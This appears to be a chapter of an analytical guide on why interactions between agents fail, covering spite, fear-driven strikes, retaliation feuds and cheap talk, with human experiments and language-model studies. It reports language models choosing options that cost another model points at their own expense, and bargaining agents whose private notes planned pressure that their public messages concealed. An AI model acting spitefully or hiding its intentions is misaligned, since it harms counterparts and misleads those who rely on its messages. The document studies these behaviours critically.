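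Clifton describes an unforgiving agent as one that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two such agents want different settlements, they act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. A counterpart that accepts an unforgiving agent's terms may never see its hostility.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) calls an agent's orientation competitive if the agent maximises the difference between its own payoff and the other's. This preference is hostile if the agent values being ahead for its own sake. A firm that undercuts a rival to win a contract also wants to be ahead, but only because the contract goes to the lowest bidder.

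Clifton counts unforgivingness, like spite, as a conflict-prone preference. Conflict-prone preferences need not be hostile. In the previous section's dispute over a prize of 100, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning and war cost each side 10, so war would leave A with either 90 or −10. If A enjoyed gambling so much that it preferred those odds to a certain 70, the most B would give, it would refuse every offer B was willing to make without wishing B any harm.

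### A formula for spite

In the earlier examples, a spiteful agent subtracted some multiple of the other side's payoff from its own. As a formula, with α as the multiple:

U = own payoff − α × other's payoff

An agent with α = 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with α = 1 cares only about the difference between its own payoff and the other agent's. An agent with α above 1 cares more about the other's loss than about its own gain.

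If an agent must give up k to destroy one unit of the other's payoff, it gains α from the harm, so it will do so whenever α is greater than k. The café would have to pay £5 to cost the bakery £40, or 12.5 pence per pound of damage, so it would post the reviews for their own sake if its α were above 0.125. Even mild spite can therefore make an agent's threats believable when the same threats from a selfish agent would not be.

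Spite also shrinks the range of peaceful settlements. In the dispute over 100, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30. If both are equally spiteful, A prefers a share s to war when

s − α(100 − s) ≥ 50 − 30α

so s must be at least (50 + 70α)/(1 + α). By the same reasoning, B will let A have at most (70 + 50α)/(1 + α).

| α | Acceptable shares for A if both are spiteful | Acceptable shares for A if only A is spiteful |
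|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 to 70 | 50 to 70 |
| **0.25** | 54 to 66 | 54 to 70 |
| **0.5** | 56.7 to 63.3 | 56.7 to 70 |
| **1** | 60 only | 60 to 70 |

If both sides have an α above 1, no division satisfies both. If only A is spiteful, the range never closes completely, because A can still accept a share so close to 70 that B is hardly better off than after a war.

Two mildly spiteful sides can therefore make peace if they agree on the odds and know each other's preferences. Mild spite is dangerous mainly because it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, so another problem can more easily lead to war. Suppose each side overrates its own chance of winning by 5 percentage points, so A puts its chance at 65 per cent and B at 45 per cent. Without spite, A wants at least 55 and B will let it have up to 65, so they can still agree. If both have an α of 0.5, A wants at least 61.7 and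 B will allow at most 58.3, so they fight. Neither the optimism nor the spite would have caused this war alone, so an investigator who finds evidence of spite should keep looking for a second cause.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001), 116 participants played in groups of four. Everyone first earned money by betting, but two players in each group got larger stakes and then a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone knew about these advantages. By the final stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others had about £6. Each player could then anonymously pay to destroy the others' money, at 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

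Although nobody could gain money by doing this, 62.5 per cent of players did it, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. Among players who appeared to understand the rules, 62.3 per cent did it.

The formula implies that anyone who paid the top price had an α above 0.25, but a fixed α describes these players poorly. Their decision to destroy money did not clearly depend on the price, and most destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of the second richest player's. Players who had received no gift also cared whether a target had won the money or been given it. Zizzo and Oswald concluded that disadvantaged players were reacting to undeserved wealth, while favoured players were partly retaliating in advance against people they expected to attack them.

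A follow-up experiment, *Fear the evil eye*, made such retaliation pointless. Every player made a decision, but the experimenters carried out only one, chosen at random, so a player whose decision counted could not lose money to the others. Almost half the players still paid to destroy money.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove unfairness as well. Forty students in the Netherlands earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, both members of a pair could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings at no cost to themselves. They had the same expected earnings, and neither had done anything to deserve punishment when the game began.

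In one version of Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, players could see exactly what their partners had done, and they destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In the other, a random loss partly hid the partner's action, and players destroyed money in 39.4 per cent of decisions. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had restrained players in the open version, and that many people enjoy being nasty.

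The second conclusion is much less secure. Destruction was free, so a selfish player had no reason to avoid it, and boredom or an α barely above zero would have been enough to prompt it. Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that players may also have wanted to be ahead of their partners, or retaliated in advance for an attack they expected. However, players with low earnings were not noticeably more destructive, and players did not destroy more after heavier losses.

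*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) used a one-round game in which players could pay to destroy another player's money. They did so significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Players had no strategic reason to do harm in either version, so having chance as an excuse seems to have mattered. People who rarely do harm openly may therefore still feel some spite that guilt or shame normally keeps them from acting on.

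### Striking first out of fear

If both sides can attack, a harmful act may come from fear, spite or both. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, separated these motives by taking away one side's ability to attack. Two players each started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen away from the other player and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept everything.

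*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports that almost half the players attacked when both could, compared with 1 in 26 when only one player had a working attack button. The paper also reports a replication.

A player who did not fear being attacked would compare 1,500 yen each with the result of attacking, which was 1,400 for the attacker and 500 for the other player. By the formula, attacking is worthwhile if α is above 0.1, so very few of the 26 can have been that spiteful. Many players in the experiment by Zizzo and Oswald paid similar amounts to do harm. The most likely reason for the difference is that the players in Japan started with equal amounts, so they had no undeserved wealth to resent. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including country and group size.

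Even a selfish player could have good reason to attack out of fear. Suppose a player expects the other to attack with probability q, and each is equally likely to be faster if both try. Waiting yields 1,500(1 − q) + 500q on average, and attacking yields 1,400(1 − q) + 950q, so attacking is better if q is above about 18 per cent. The fear was justified, since almost half the players did attack. As in the Stag Hunt, both players do best by trusting each other, but here the cautious choice inflicts a loss on the other player. An attack made out of fear is therefore deliberate conflict, even though the attacker has no hostile preference.

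The replication gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and halved the damage to 500 yen. By the same calculation, attacking was worthwhile only if q was above one third, and the attack rate fell to 19.3 per cent. The experimenters grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but being in the same group made no difference.

The students also rated how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Only 5 of the 176 preferred a successful attack to mutual restraint. Of the 34 who attacked, 17 preferred restraint, 12 rated the two outcomes equally and 5 preferred the attack. Attackers had worried more beforehand that the other player would be faster. Fear explains most of these results well, but the 12 who were indifferent may have been mildly spiteful, since a purely selfish player would have preferred 1,000 yen to 900.

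In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a longer version in which players accumulated earnings over many rounds. A strike destroyed everything the opponent had earned, severely reduced what it could earn later and prevented it from striking back. The attacker gained only safety. The researchers used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust made players much less hostile. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80 per cent of players struck out of fear.

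Abbink, Dong and Huang then let players buy weapons, so that only the better-armed player could strike without destroying itself. When one player started with a small advantage, a strike occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When the players could also earn money by bargaining with each other, this fell to 7 of 26 pairs. In two versions without a built-in advantage, 82 per cent of the people who bought weapons said they did so for protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to attack. Evidently, people can destroy one another's earnings because they overestimate how many others would do so for pleasure.

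### How training could make an agent spiteful

Evolutionary theorists have described how natural selection can favour spite, and Clifton argues that AI training could create similar pressures. Suppose a developer trains two agents against each other and keeps the one with the higher score. If an agent loses 20 points by refusing a deal and its opponent loses 50, refusing improves the agent's score relative to its opponent's by 30. Training then rewards the agent as if its α were 1, although nobody told it to value harm.

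This pressure is usually weaker in a larger group. If the developer compares each agent's score with the average of the n − 1 others, a point lost by one opponent lowers that average by only 1/(n − 1). With 11 agents, the effective α towards each opponent is 0.1. The same refusal would then lower the opponents' average by 5 points but lose the agent 20, so training would discourage it. Selecting agents for their own total scores would remove the incentive to harm opponents, unless the opponents' losses also affected those totals.

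Spite can also help an agent bargain. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that training might favour spite because it works as a commitment. In the dispute over 100, a selfish B will let A have up to 70. If B's α is 1 and A knows it, A can get no more than 60, so B keeps at least 40 instead of 30. If A does not know this and demands 70, they fight.

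Removing spite could make an AI system easier to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this danger but doubts it outweighs the benefits, partly because rivals would make worse offers to a less spiteful system only if they noticed the change.

An AI system might also learn spite from people by mistaking their errors, such as the fixed-pie error mentioned earlier, for preferences. These arguments concern what training could do, and an agent that learns to harm rivals in tournaments may not do so elsewhere. If it harms them only when their performance is being scored, its goal may be to win, and it may place no value on their losses.

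### Spiteful choices by language models

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) had eight language models choose how to allocate points between themselves and another model. In one set of options, A gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, while B gave them 4 and 2. Choosing B over A leaves the chooser with 1 point less and the other model with 5 less, so an agent that follows the formula prefers B if its α is above 0.2.

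Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small 3.2 consistently chose B. At least some models that chose B understood the payoffs. GPT-5 mini, for example, correctly explained that A offered the most points but would leave it "worse off comparatively". But choosing B does not prove spite, because an agent that merely disliked being behind would choose it too.

Llama 4 Maverick's choices are stronger evidence. In another set, B gave the chooser 4 and the other model 1, while C gave the chooser 2 and the other model −2. The chooser was ahead either way, so dislike of being behind would not justify C. Choosing C over B requires an α above two thirds. In this set, Llama moved from moderate choices to options that heavily penalised the other model and lowered Llama's own payoff. Qwen3-30B also gave up four points to hurt its opponent in one game, but only after an aggressive move, so it may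 have been retaliating.

The prompts in *neuralFOMO* make even Llama's choices hard to interpret. They described a 100-point evaluation and included whether each model was ahead or behind, so the task could reasonably be read as beating the other model. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to maximise their combined payoff when they were told the game was not zero-sum and asked to plan over several rounds. Different instructions might have made the models in *neuralFOMO* look less spiteful.

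The labels in *neuralFOMO* are also unreliable. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative because it justified option B by appealing to fairness, but when Claude and DeepSeek choose the same option, they say that ethical language may mask competition. Their score for how far a model puts itself first is highest when the model takes the fewest points. The models' choices are better evidence than the scores, but all eight models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

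Psychologists have a standard test that avoids much of this confusion, and *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies it to language models. The chooser divides resources between itself and another party six times, with nine options each time. The result is an angle:

arctan((average for other − 50)/(average for self − 50))

An angle below −12.04 degrees counts as competitive. An agent that averaged 85 for itself and 40 for the other party, for example, would score about −16 degrees. The other party makes no choices, so fear of attack and retaliation should not affect the result. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* sorted models' written reasoning into just two types, prosocial and individualistic, with no competitive type, so its results cannot show whether any model was competitive.

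A model may also choose a harmful option by mistake. In the four-option game, an agent choosing at random would pass up the largest payoff three quarters of the time and could easily look spiteful. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates models' preferences and errors together. These preferences include the weight a model puts on its partner's payoff and its liking or dislike of inequality.

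Errors are a particular concern in games with several rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which group members contributed to a shared pot and could pay to punish one another. People normally contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and did not drop even in a final round that the prompt had announced. Teo concluded that the models were not reasoning through the game as it unfolded. If such an agent punished a generous partner, that would be weak evidence of spite.

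## What patterns of behaviour reveal about the cause

An agent that punishes a generous partner may be spiteful, or it may have expected an attack or misread the rules. Most single acts in a failed interaction are ambiguous in this way, because an act depends on the agent's goals, its beliefs about the other side and its ability to work out its best move, and an investigator usually sees only the act.

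### Why one choice fits several explanations

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player a share of some money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose a proposer with €10 offers €4.50. A selfish proposer would do this if it thought that 95 per cent of people would accept €4.50 but only 30 per cent would accept €1.50. It would expect €5.23 (0.95 × €5.50) from the higher offer and €2.55 (0.30 × €8.50) from the lower one. A proposer who dislikes unequal shares might also offer €4.50, even if it expected people to accept anything.

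Economists call this an identification problem, because the choices alone cannot separate the two explanations, however many proposers make the same offer. Experimenters have often avoided the problem by assuming that players predict one another correctly, a habit the economist Charles Manski criticised in 2002. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he argued that researchers should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

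In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) tried to separate fairness from fear of rejection in a representative sample of Dutch people. After 377 proposers had made their offers, the researchers asked them how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each possible offer. The proposers' answers differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted their offers better than one that assumed their beliefs were correct. It also came very close to predicting how other people divided the money when the recipient could not refuse, which is good evidence that it had separated the two motives.

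*Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that even without data on beliefs, people's choices can limit the possible share who have a given motive. Suppose 60 of 100 proposers offer €4.50 and 40 offer €1.50. The 40 are clearly not insisting on fairness, but the 60 may be either fair-minded or just cautious, so the share of fair-minded proposers is between 0 and 60 per cent.

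Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is much harder when the agent may lack skill. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a goal plus a planner, the process that turns the goal into behaviour. They prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. A purchasing agent that keeps booking the wrong slot for a lorry may therefore be skilfully blocking the delivery, or it may want the delivery and be very bad at planning.

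Armstrong and Mindermann show that an investigator can't work out what an agent wants from its behaviour just by choosing the simplest explanation. If the investigator reverses both the goal and the planner, the new explanation describes an agent that wants the opposite and is reliably bad at getting it. This agent behaves exactly as the original does, and describing it takes hardly any more information.

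In their poker example, two opposite goals could lead Alice to the same action, and neither explanation assumes she is incompetent. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want Bob's money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards.

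In practice, an observer could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that the observer is still assuming a good deal about how people's choices relate to their wishes, and that no amount of observation can replace that assumption. For the small games considered here, it is usually enough to assume only that an agent that can correctly explain a payoff table will mostly choose what it prefers.

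### Missing each other half the time

Some games often end in failure even when every player is rational, well informed and free of ill will. One example is the equilibrium mentioned earlier in which both players in Bach or Stravinsky choose at random. With the original payoffs of 3 and 2, suppose the Bach lover picks Bach with probability p. The Stravinsky lover then expects 2p from choosing Bach and 3(1 − p) from choosing Stravinsky. It is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives p = 3/5. The same calculation applies to the other player, so each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5.

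| | Stravinsky lover picks Bach (0.4) | Stravinsky lover picks Stravinsky (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover picks Bach (0.6)** | Meet, 24% | Miss, 36% |
| **Bach lover picks Stravinsky (0.4)** | Miss, 16% | Meet, 24% |

The misses add up to the 52 per cent given earlier. In about seven out of ten of them, both players insist on their own favourite, so an observer who saw only one evening would probably think them stubborn. A longer record is more useful because truly stubborn players never both give way, while these two do so in 16 per cent of their meetings. This pair would also miss each other five times running only about 4 per cent of the time, since 0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04.

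### Five patterns and their exceptions

Several patterns in a longer record can help an investigator narrow down the cause, although each has exceptions.

| Pattern | Makes more likely | Makes less likely | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure fades as the same agents keep meeting** | Different conventions, inexperience | Hostility, lasting lack of ability | A hostile agent may behave once its partner can retaliate |
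| **Failure follows one agent to every partner** | Lack of ability, general hostility | A clash between two particular conventions | The agent may have a convention that nobody else shares |
| **Failure occurs only with certain partners** | Different conventions, a grudge, hostility to outsiders | General lack of ability | Some partners may be harder to work with |
| **Refusal continues as it costs the agent more** | Hostility, firm principle | Caution, a calculated gamble | The agent may be protecting its reputation, or may not understand the cost |
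| **Failure stops when the partner concedes** | Incompatible demands, a calculated gamble | Strong hostility | A greedy agent may respond to a concession by asking for more |

If the bakery's and café's purchasing agents fail to match because their habits differ, they should start to match after a few missed lorries, since either gains by switching. But agents that want to match can also keep failing. The Llama agents described earlier nearly always switched after a mismatch, so two of them could keep swapping names and missing each other. The weakest-link groups did worse with repetition because their members lost confidence in one another. An investigator should therefore check how the agents' choices change as well as whether the failures stop. Two agents that swap slots every week are trying to match, but an agent that moves away whenever its partner moves towards it may be trying to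 avoid a match.

If the café's agent fails with the bakery, a butcher and a florist, but those three book successfully with one another, the cause probably lies in the café's agent. It could be malice or a misread calendar. Checking whether the errors help or hurt its partners can help distinguish the two, because misreading a calendar should sometimes help a partner by accident, while malice should almost always hurt it. For example, if the café's agent always books one day later than it means to, it will match any partner that wants the later day.

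A cross-play matrix can show an agent failing with only some of its partners. A clash of conventions explains this pattern well, but so does a grudge. Investigators can tell the two apart by checking whether the agent worked well with those partners until one of them harmed it, since a clash of conventions should be there from the first meeting.

Raising the price of refusal helps identify the cause mainly when the agent keeps refusing anyway. A cautious agent or a bargainer should give way once refusing becomes expensive enough, but so should a mildly spiteful one. By the earlier formula, an agent with an α of 0.2 will give up at most 20 pence to make its partner lose a pound. An agent that stops refusing when the price rises to 30 pence could therefore still be mildly spiteful, but not strongly so.

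An agent's response to concessions is similarly limited as evidence of hostility. Suppose the Bach lover agrees to attend Stravinsky every time. The Stravinsky lover then gets 3 and its partner gets 2, so a spiteful Stravinsky lover values the evening at 3 − 2α and will still attend if α is below 1.5. An agent that refuses a complete concession is therefore either very spiteful or confused, but one that accepts may still be quite spiteful.

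### From a pattern to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a pattern should change an investigator's mind. Suppose that before seeing the record, the investigator gives a 70 per cent chance to mismatched conventions and a 30 per cent chance to hostility. The failure then persists over many meetings. The investigator thinks this would happen with probability 0.1 if the conventions were mismatched and 0.8 if one agent were hostile. The chance of hostility is now

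(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

Persistence is eight times as likely under hostility as under miscoordination, so it raises the odds of hostility from 3:7 to 24:7, or about 77 per cent. If the investigator had initially thought hostility only 5 per cent likely, the same evidence would have raised it to about 30 per cent.

All these numbers are invented, but the list of causes is probably a bigger weakness, because leaving out a cause that explains the evidence well makes the others look more likely than they are. Suppose the investigator had also considered a lack of ability, with starting chances of 60 per cent for mismatch, 25 per cent for hostility and 15 per cent for inability, and thought that failure would persist with probability 0.9 if an agent was unable to do better. The chance of hostility would then be 0.2/0.395, or about 51 per cent.

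An investigator can also count the same evidence twice. If the agents fail in 50 further meetings, the investigator should not multiply the odds by eight for each one, because the same stubborn habit or faulty calendar could cause all 50 failures. A different kind of evidence, such as a refusal to accept a complete concession, would add much more.

### How an accident becomes a feud

Retaliation can turn one mistake into a long record of harmful acts. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In one round, the first player defects by accident. The second copies that defection in the next round, while the first cooperates. The first then defects in response, and they keep taking turns defecting.

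Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle such accidents. In their most generous version of the game, a player could give up 2 points to give its partner 8. Two cooperators each gained 6 points per round, while two tit-for-tat players caught in a feud would alternate between gaining 8 and losing 2, for an average of 3. Another accident could end the feud, or start a spell of mutual defection in which both got nothing. Over a long enough game, the players would defect about half the time, although neither ever intended to defect first.

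After each round, a pair had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. In some sessions, the computer reversed each player's move with a probability of 1 in 8 or 1 in 16. Players knew these odds and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

| Chance of a reversed move | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Overall cooperation |
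|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| **1 in 16** | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| **1 in 8** | 66% | 32% | 59% |

People were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. This leniency makes sense. Suppose 80 per cent of partners always try to cooperate, 20 per cent always try to defect, and the computer reverses one move in eight. After one defection, there is a 36 per cent chance that the partner meant to cooperate. After two in a row, the chance is about 8 per cent. A player who waits for a second defection before retaliating avoids much needless retaliation and risks only one more bad round against a real defector.

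Leniency also helps dishonest partners hide deliberate defection. Some players told the researchers that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer. In their estimates, the researchers found no significant share of players who cooperated once and then always defected, so this trick was probably uncommon.

An estimated 14 to 29 per cent of players defected throughout in the sessions with the higher error rate. They were not necessarily hostile. Fudenberg and colleagues note that always defecting is the best reply for someone who believes most other players will do the same. Constant defection did poorly in the versions where many people were willing to cooperate, so these players may have been too pessimistic.

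The accidents helped the researchers tell forgiving players from unforgiving ones. If two people cooperate in every round, nobody learns how either would have responded to a defection. But how researchers label a player's behaviour still depends on which strategies they consider. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues) reanalysed the same data with an extra strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat. Payback accounted for most of the behaviour that the original analysis had attributed to tit-for-tat.

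If people retaliate because they mistake accidents for attacks, telling them what their partner intended should reduce retaliation. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran the game with an error rate of 1 in 8 and showed players both the intended and the actual move. Showing the intended move raised cooperation from 59 to 75 per cent in the generous version, close to the 78 per cent without errors. It rose from 32 to 60 per cent in a less generous version, where cooperating gave the partner only one and a half times what it cost.

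The result for the generous version is fairly strong evidence that uncertainty about intentions had caused much of the lost cooperation. The larger rise in the less generous version is harder to interpret, because constant defection was the only equilibrium there while intentions were hidden, so revealing them also gave selfish players a new reason to cooperate. With intentions revealed, players responded to a partner's intended move 82 per cent of the time when it differed from the actual one, but about 15 per cent of players in the less generous version used a strategy that punished accidental defections as well as intended ones.

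To recognise a feud that began by accident, an investigator can compare what an agent does after its partner cooperates with what it does after its partner defects. A tit-for-tat player defects almost only after a defection, while a hostile player also defects after cooperation. The comparison fails once both sides defect every round, because neither sees the other cooperate. It is also little help with an agent that never forgives, such as GPT-4 in a study described later, because after one accident such an agent behaves just like a hostile one.

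### Escalation between driving agents

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, looked for patterns of this kind in language models. Two agents bargained over a shared road, one for self-driving cars and the other for cars with human drivers. In each round, each agent claimed a share of the road and sent a message. Claims totalling 100 per cent or less counted as an agreement. If the agents had not agreed after five rounds, each group of cars got a share in proportion to its numbers. Every extra round reduced the value of the result by 10 per cent, so this fallback was worth only about 66 per cent of what the same division would have been worth in the first round.

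Both agents ran on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model from 2025, and they reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Pairs prompted to bargain aggressively agreed about 30 per cent of the time, while pairs prompted to be fair agreed almost every time.

Zhou and colleagues defined conflict escalation as a message that criticised or pressed the other side, followed by a higher claim from the agent that received it. Escalation appeared in all 330 breakdowns but in only 20 of the 750 agreements (2.7 per cent). How well it appears to predict breakdown depends partly on this definition.

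Gemma3-12B also labelled the messages. It was given only the current message and the one before it, not the result of the trial, so the labels were independent of the outcome. The other half of the definition was not independent of the outcome, because a higher claim pushes the total further above 100 per cent and so directly makes agreement harder.

Breakdowns also offered more opportunities to escalate than agreements did. An agent cannot escalate in the first round, because it has no earlier claim to raise. Every breakdown lasted five rounds, while most agreements were reached in the first. Zhou and colleagues report 4,958 turns, two per round. The 330 breakdowns account for 3,300 of them, which leaves 1,658 turns, or 829 rounds, for the 750 agreements. At most 79 agreements can therefore have gone beyond the first round, and at least 671 had no chance to escalate. Among the agreements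 that did go further, at least 20 in 79, or about 25 per cent, showed escalation. That is still far below the 100 per cent for breakdowns, but the gap is much smaller than when all 750 agreements are counted. Zhou and colleagues warn that longer trials offer more opportunities to escalate and that the pattern is not evidence of a cause.

Another of the paper's measures is more convincing. In 49.5 per cent of interactions that ended in agreement, an agent acknowledged the other's point after the other had offered reasons or an acknowledgement of its own. This happened in only 19.7 per cent of those that broke down, even though they lasted longer and gave the agents more chances to do it. The prompts could still explain much of the difference, since an agent told to be fair is more likely both to acknowledge a point and to agree.

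Harsh language was a poor guide to the outcome. When one agent demanded that the other change its position, the other responded with a similar demand 43 per cent of the time in interactions that ended in agreement and 42 per cent of the time in those that broke down. The agents' public messages were also unreliable guides to their plans. Each agent wrote a private note alongside its message, and the attitude in the two matched in only 44.5 per cent of turns. In 236 turns, an agent planned in its note to pressure its opponent but offered only reasons in its public message.

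One deadlock shows why it helps to work through the payoffs. Both agents had aggressive instructions. The agent for self-driving cars lowered its claim by 5 points each round, from 85 to 65 per cent, while the agent for human drivers raised its claim by the same amount, from 30 to 50 per cent, so the two claims always added up to 115 per cent. In its private notes, the human drivers' agent dismissed one of the other agent's concessions as a "stalling tactic".

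Greed may explain why an agent asks for more after every concession, but it cannot explain what the human drivers' agent did in the last round. The agent had seen its opponent claim 65 per cent of the road and knew that no more rounds would follow. It could have claimed the remaining 35 per cent and got it. Instead it claimed 50 per cent, which triggered the fallback and gave human drivers 22 per cent and self-driving cars 78 per cent. Spite cannot explain this choice either, because the fallback gave the opponent 13 percentage points more than it had asked for. The agent may have refused on principle, but its instructions were to get as much of the road as possible, so the most likely explanation is that it failed to work out what would happen if it refused.

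## Communication before play as a test

The driving agents exchanged messages in every round, so there is no record of how they would have done without them. An investigator can learn more by running the same game with and without messages. Suppose the bakery's and the café's purchasing agents keep booking different days. If neither knows which day the other will pick, a message from the bakery's agent saying "I am booking Tuesday" should let them book the same day. If the café's agent wants the bakery to go without flour, the same message only helps it choose a different day.

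The messages in such a test should be cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly change the payoffs, they bind nobody and they can't be verified. A deposit or an enforceable promise would change the payoffs, and the agents might do better for that reason rather than because they knew more about each other.

A free message before play should therefore prevent failures caused by not knowing the other side's plans, but not those caused by opposed aims. This rule is only roughly right, because agents with opposed aims can end a standoff by talking if one of them gives way, and agents who share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they speak at the same time or misunderstand each other.

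| Cause of the failure | Likely effect of free messages |
|---|---|
| **Different conventions** | Repair, if the agents understand each other |
| **Doubt about the other side** | Usually repair, especially if both sides speak |
| **Incompatible demands** | A lone speaker gets its way; two speakers may clash again |
| **Brinkmanship** | Either an end to the standoff or more crashes |
| **Hidden strength** | Little, because a weak side would also claim to be strong |
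| **Gain from exploiting a cooperator** | None, if the players are selfish |
| **Hostility** | None, or more harm |
| **Lack of ability** | Repair if the message supplies what the agent lacked, otherwise little or more confusion |

### Which messages deserve belief

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) propose two tests for a message about the speaker's own plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

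In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one by the station. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. Her message passes both tests because if Roberto believes her, he will go there and she will want to go there too, and if she were going somewhere else, she would have no reason to mislead him. The station may be the focal point, but dinner there is worth only 1 to each of them instead of 3, so talking is better than relying on what stands out.

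In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" fails both tests, because the speaker would rather defect and wants its partner to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself.

Chicken is less clear-cut. "I am going straight" is self-committing, because the other driver will swerve if they believe it. But a driver who plans to swerve would say the same thing, since they get 1 if the other driver also swerves and 0.5 if not. Both drivers can make the threat, and each has a reason to doubt the other's. This may be part of why messages led to more crashes in the tests by Cobben and colleagues.

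Even a message that passes both tests is useless if the listener ignores it. There is always an equilibrium in which speakers talk nonsense and listeners ignore everything, because neither side can gain by changing alone. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. It is less safe to assume that two AI systems from different developers will do the same.

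### Two speakers who want different things

In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. The payoffs resemble those in Bach or Stravinsky, and each firm can announce its plan beforehand. The announcements settle who enters if one firm says "in" and the other says "out", but not if both say "in".

Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that the model depends on the unusual assumption that a firm staying out does better if its rival enters than if nobody does, perhaps because entering raises the rival's costs in another market where they compete. Otherwise a firm would have nothing to gain by announcing that it would stay out.

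Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the players act on the first pair of announcements that fits an equilibrium and ignore any others. If no pair fits, they choose at random, as they would have without talking.

In the original Bach or Stravinsky game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, players who randomise in equilibrium meet 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each. Suppose each player can first make one announcement, at the same moment as the other, and names its own favourite with probability q. A player then expects 1.2q + 3(1 − q) from naming its own favourite and 2q + 1.2(1 − q) from naming the other's. The two are equal when q is 9/13, or about 0.69. The announcements match 43 per cent of the time, and the players still meet in 48 per cent of the remaining cases, so they meet about 70 per cent of the time overall.

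A second round of announcements raises this to 78 per cent. It never exceeds 80 per cent, however many rounds there are, because each player insists more firmly in the early rounds when it knows there will be more chances to agree. With many rounds, each player expects a payoff of about 2, which is what it would have got by giving way at the start. This illustrates Farrell's conclusion that cheap talk cannot achieve complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

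If letting two agents talk raises their success rate from 48 to only 70 per cent, that does not show that one of them is hostile. Rational players who would both much rather coordinate than fail could do no better with one round of simultaneous messages, unless they had some way of deciding who should give way.

### One voice or two

Economists have tested these ideas in laboratory experiments where each person played with a series of partners. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) let players announce which action they planned to take. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) compared one-way and two-way messages in other games, including a Stag Hunt. The table uses the rates in Crawford's survey. For the Stag Hunt, it shows how often both players took the risky action that paid them most.

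| Messages before play | Battle of the Sexes: players matched | Stag Hunt: both took the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41% | About 0% |
| **One player sends a message** | 95% | 53% |
| **Both send a message at once** | 55% | 90% |
| **Both send messages, three rounds** | 63% | – |

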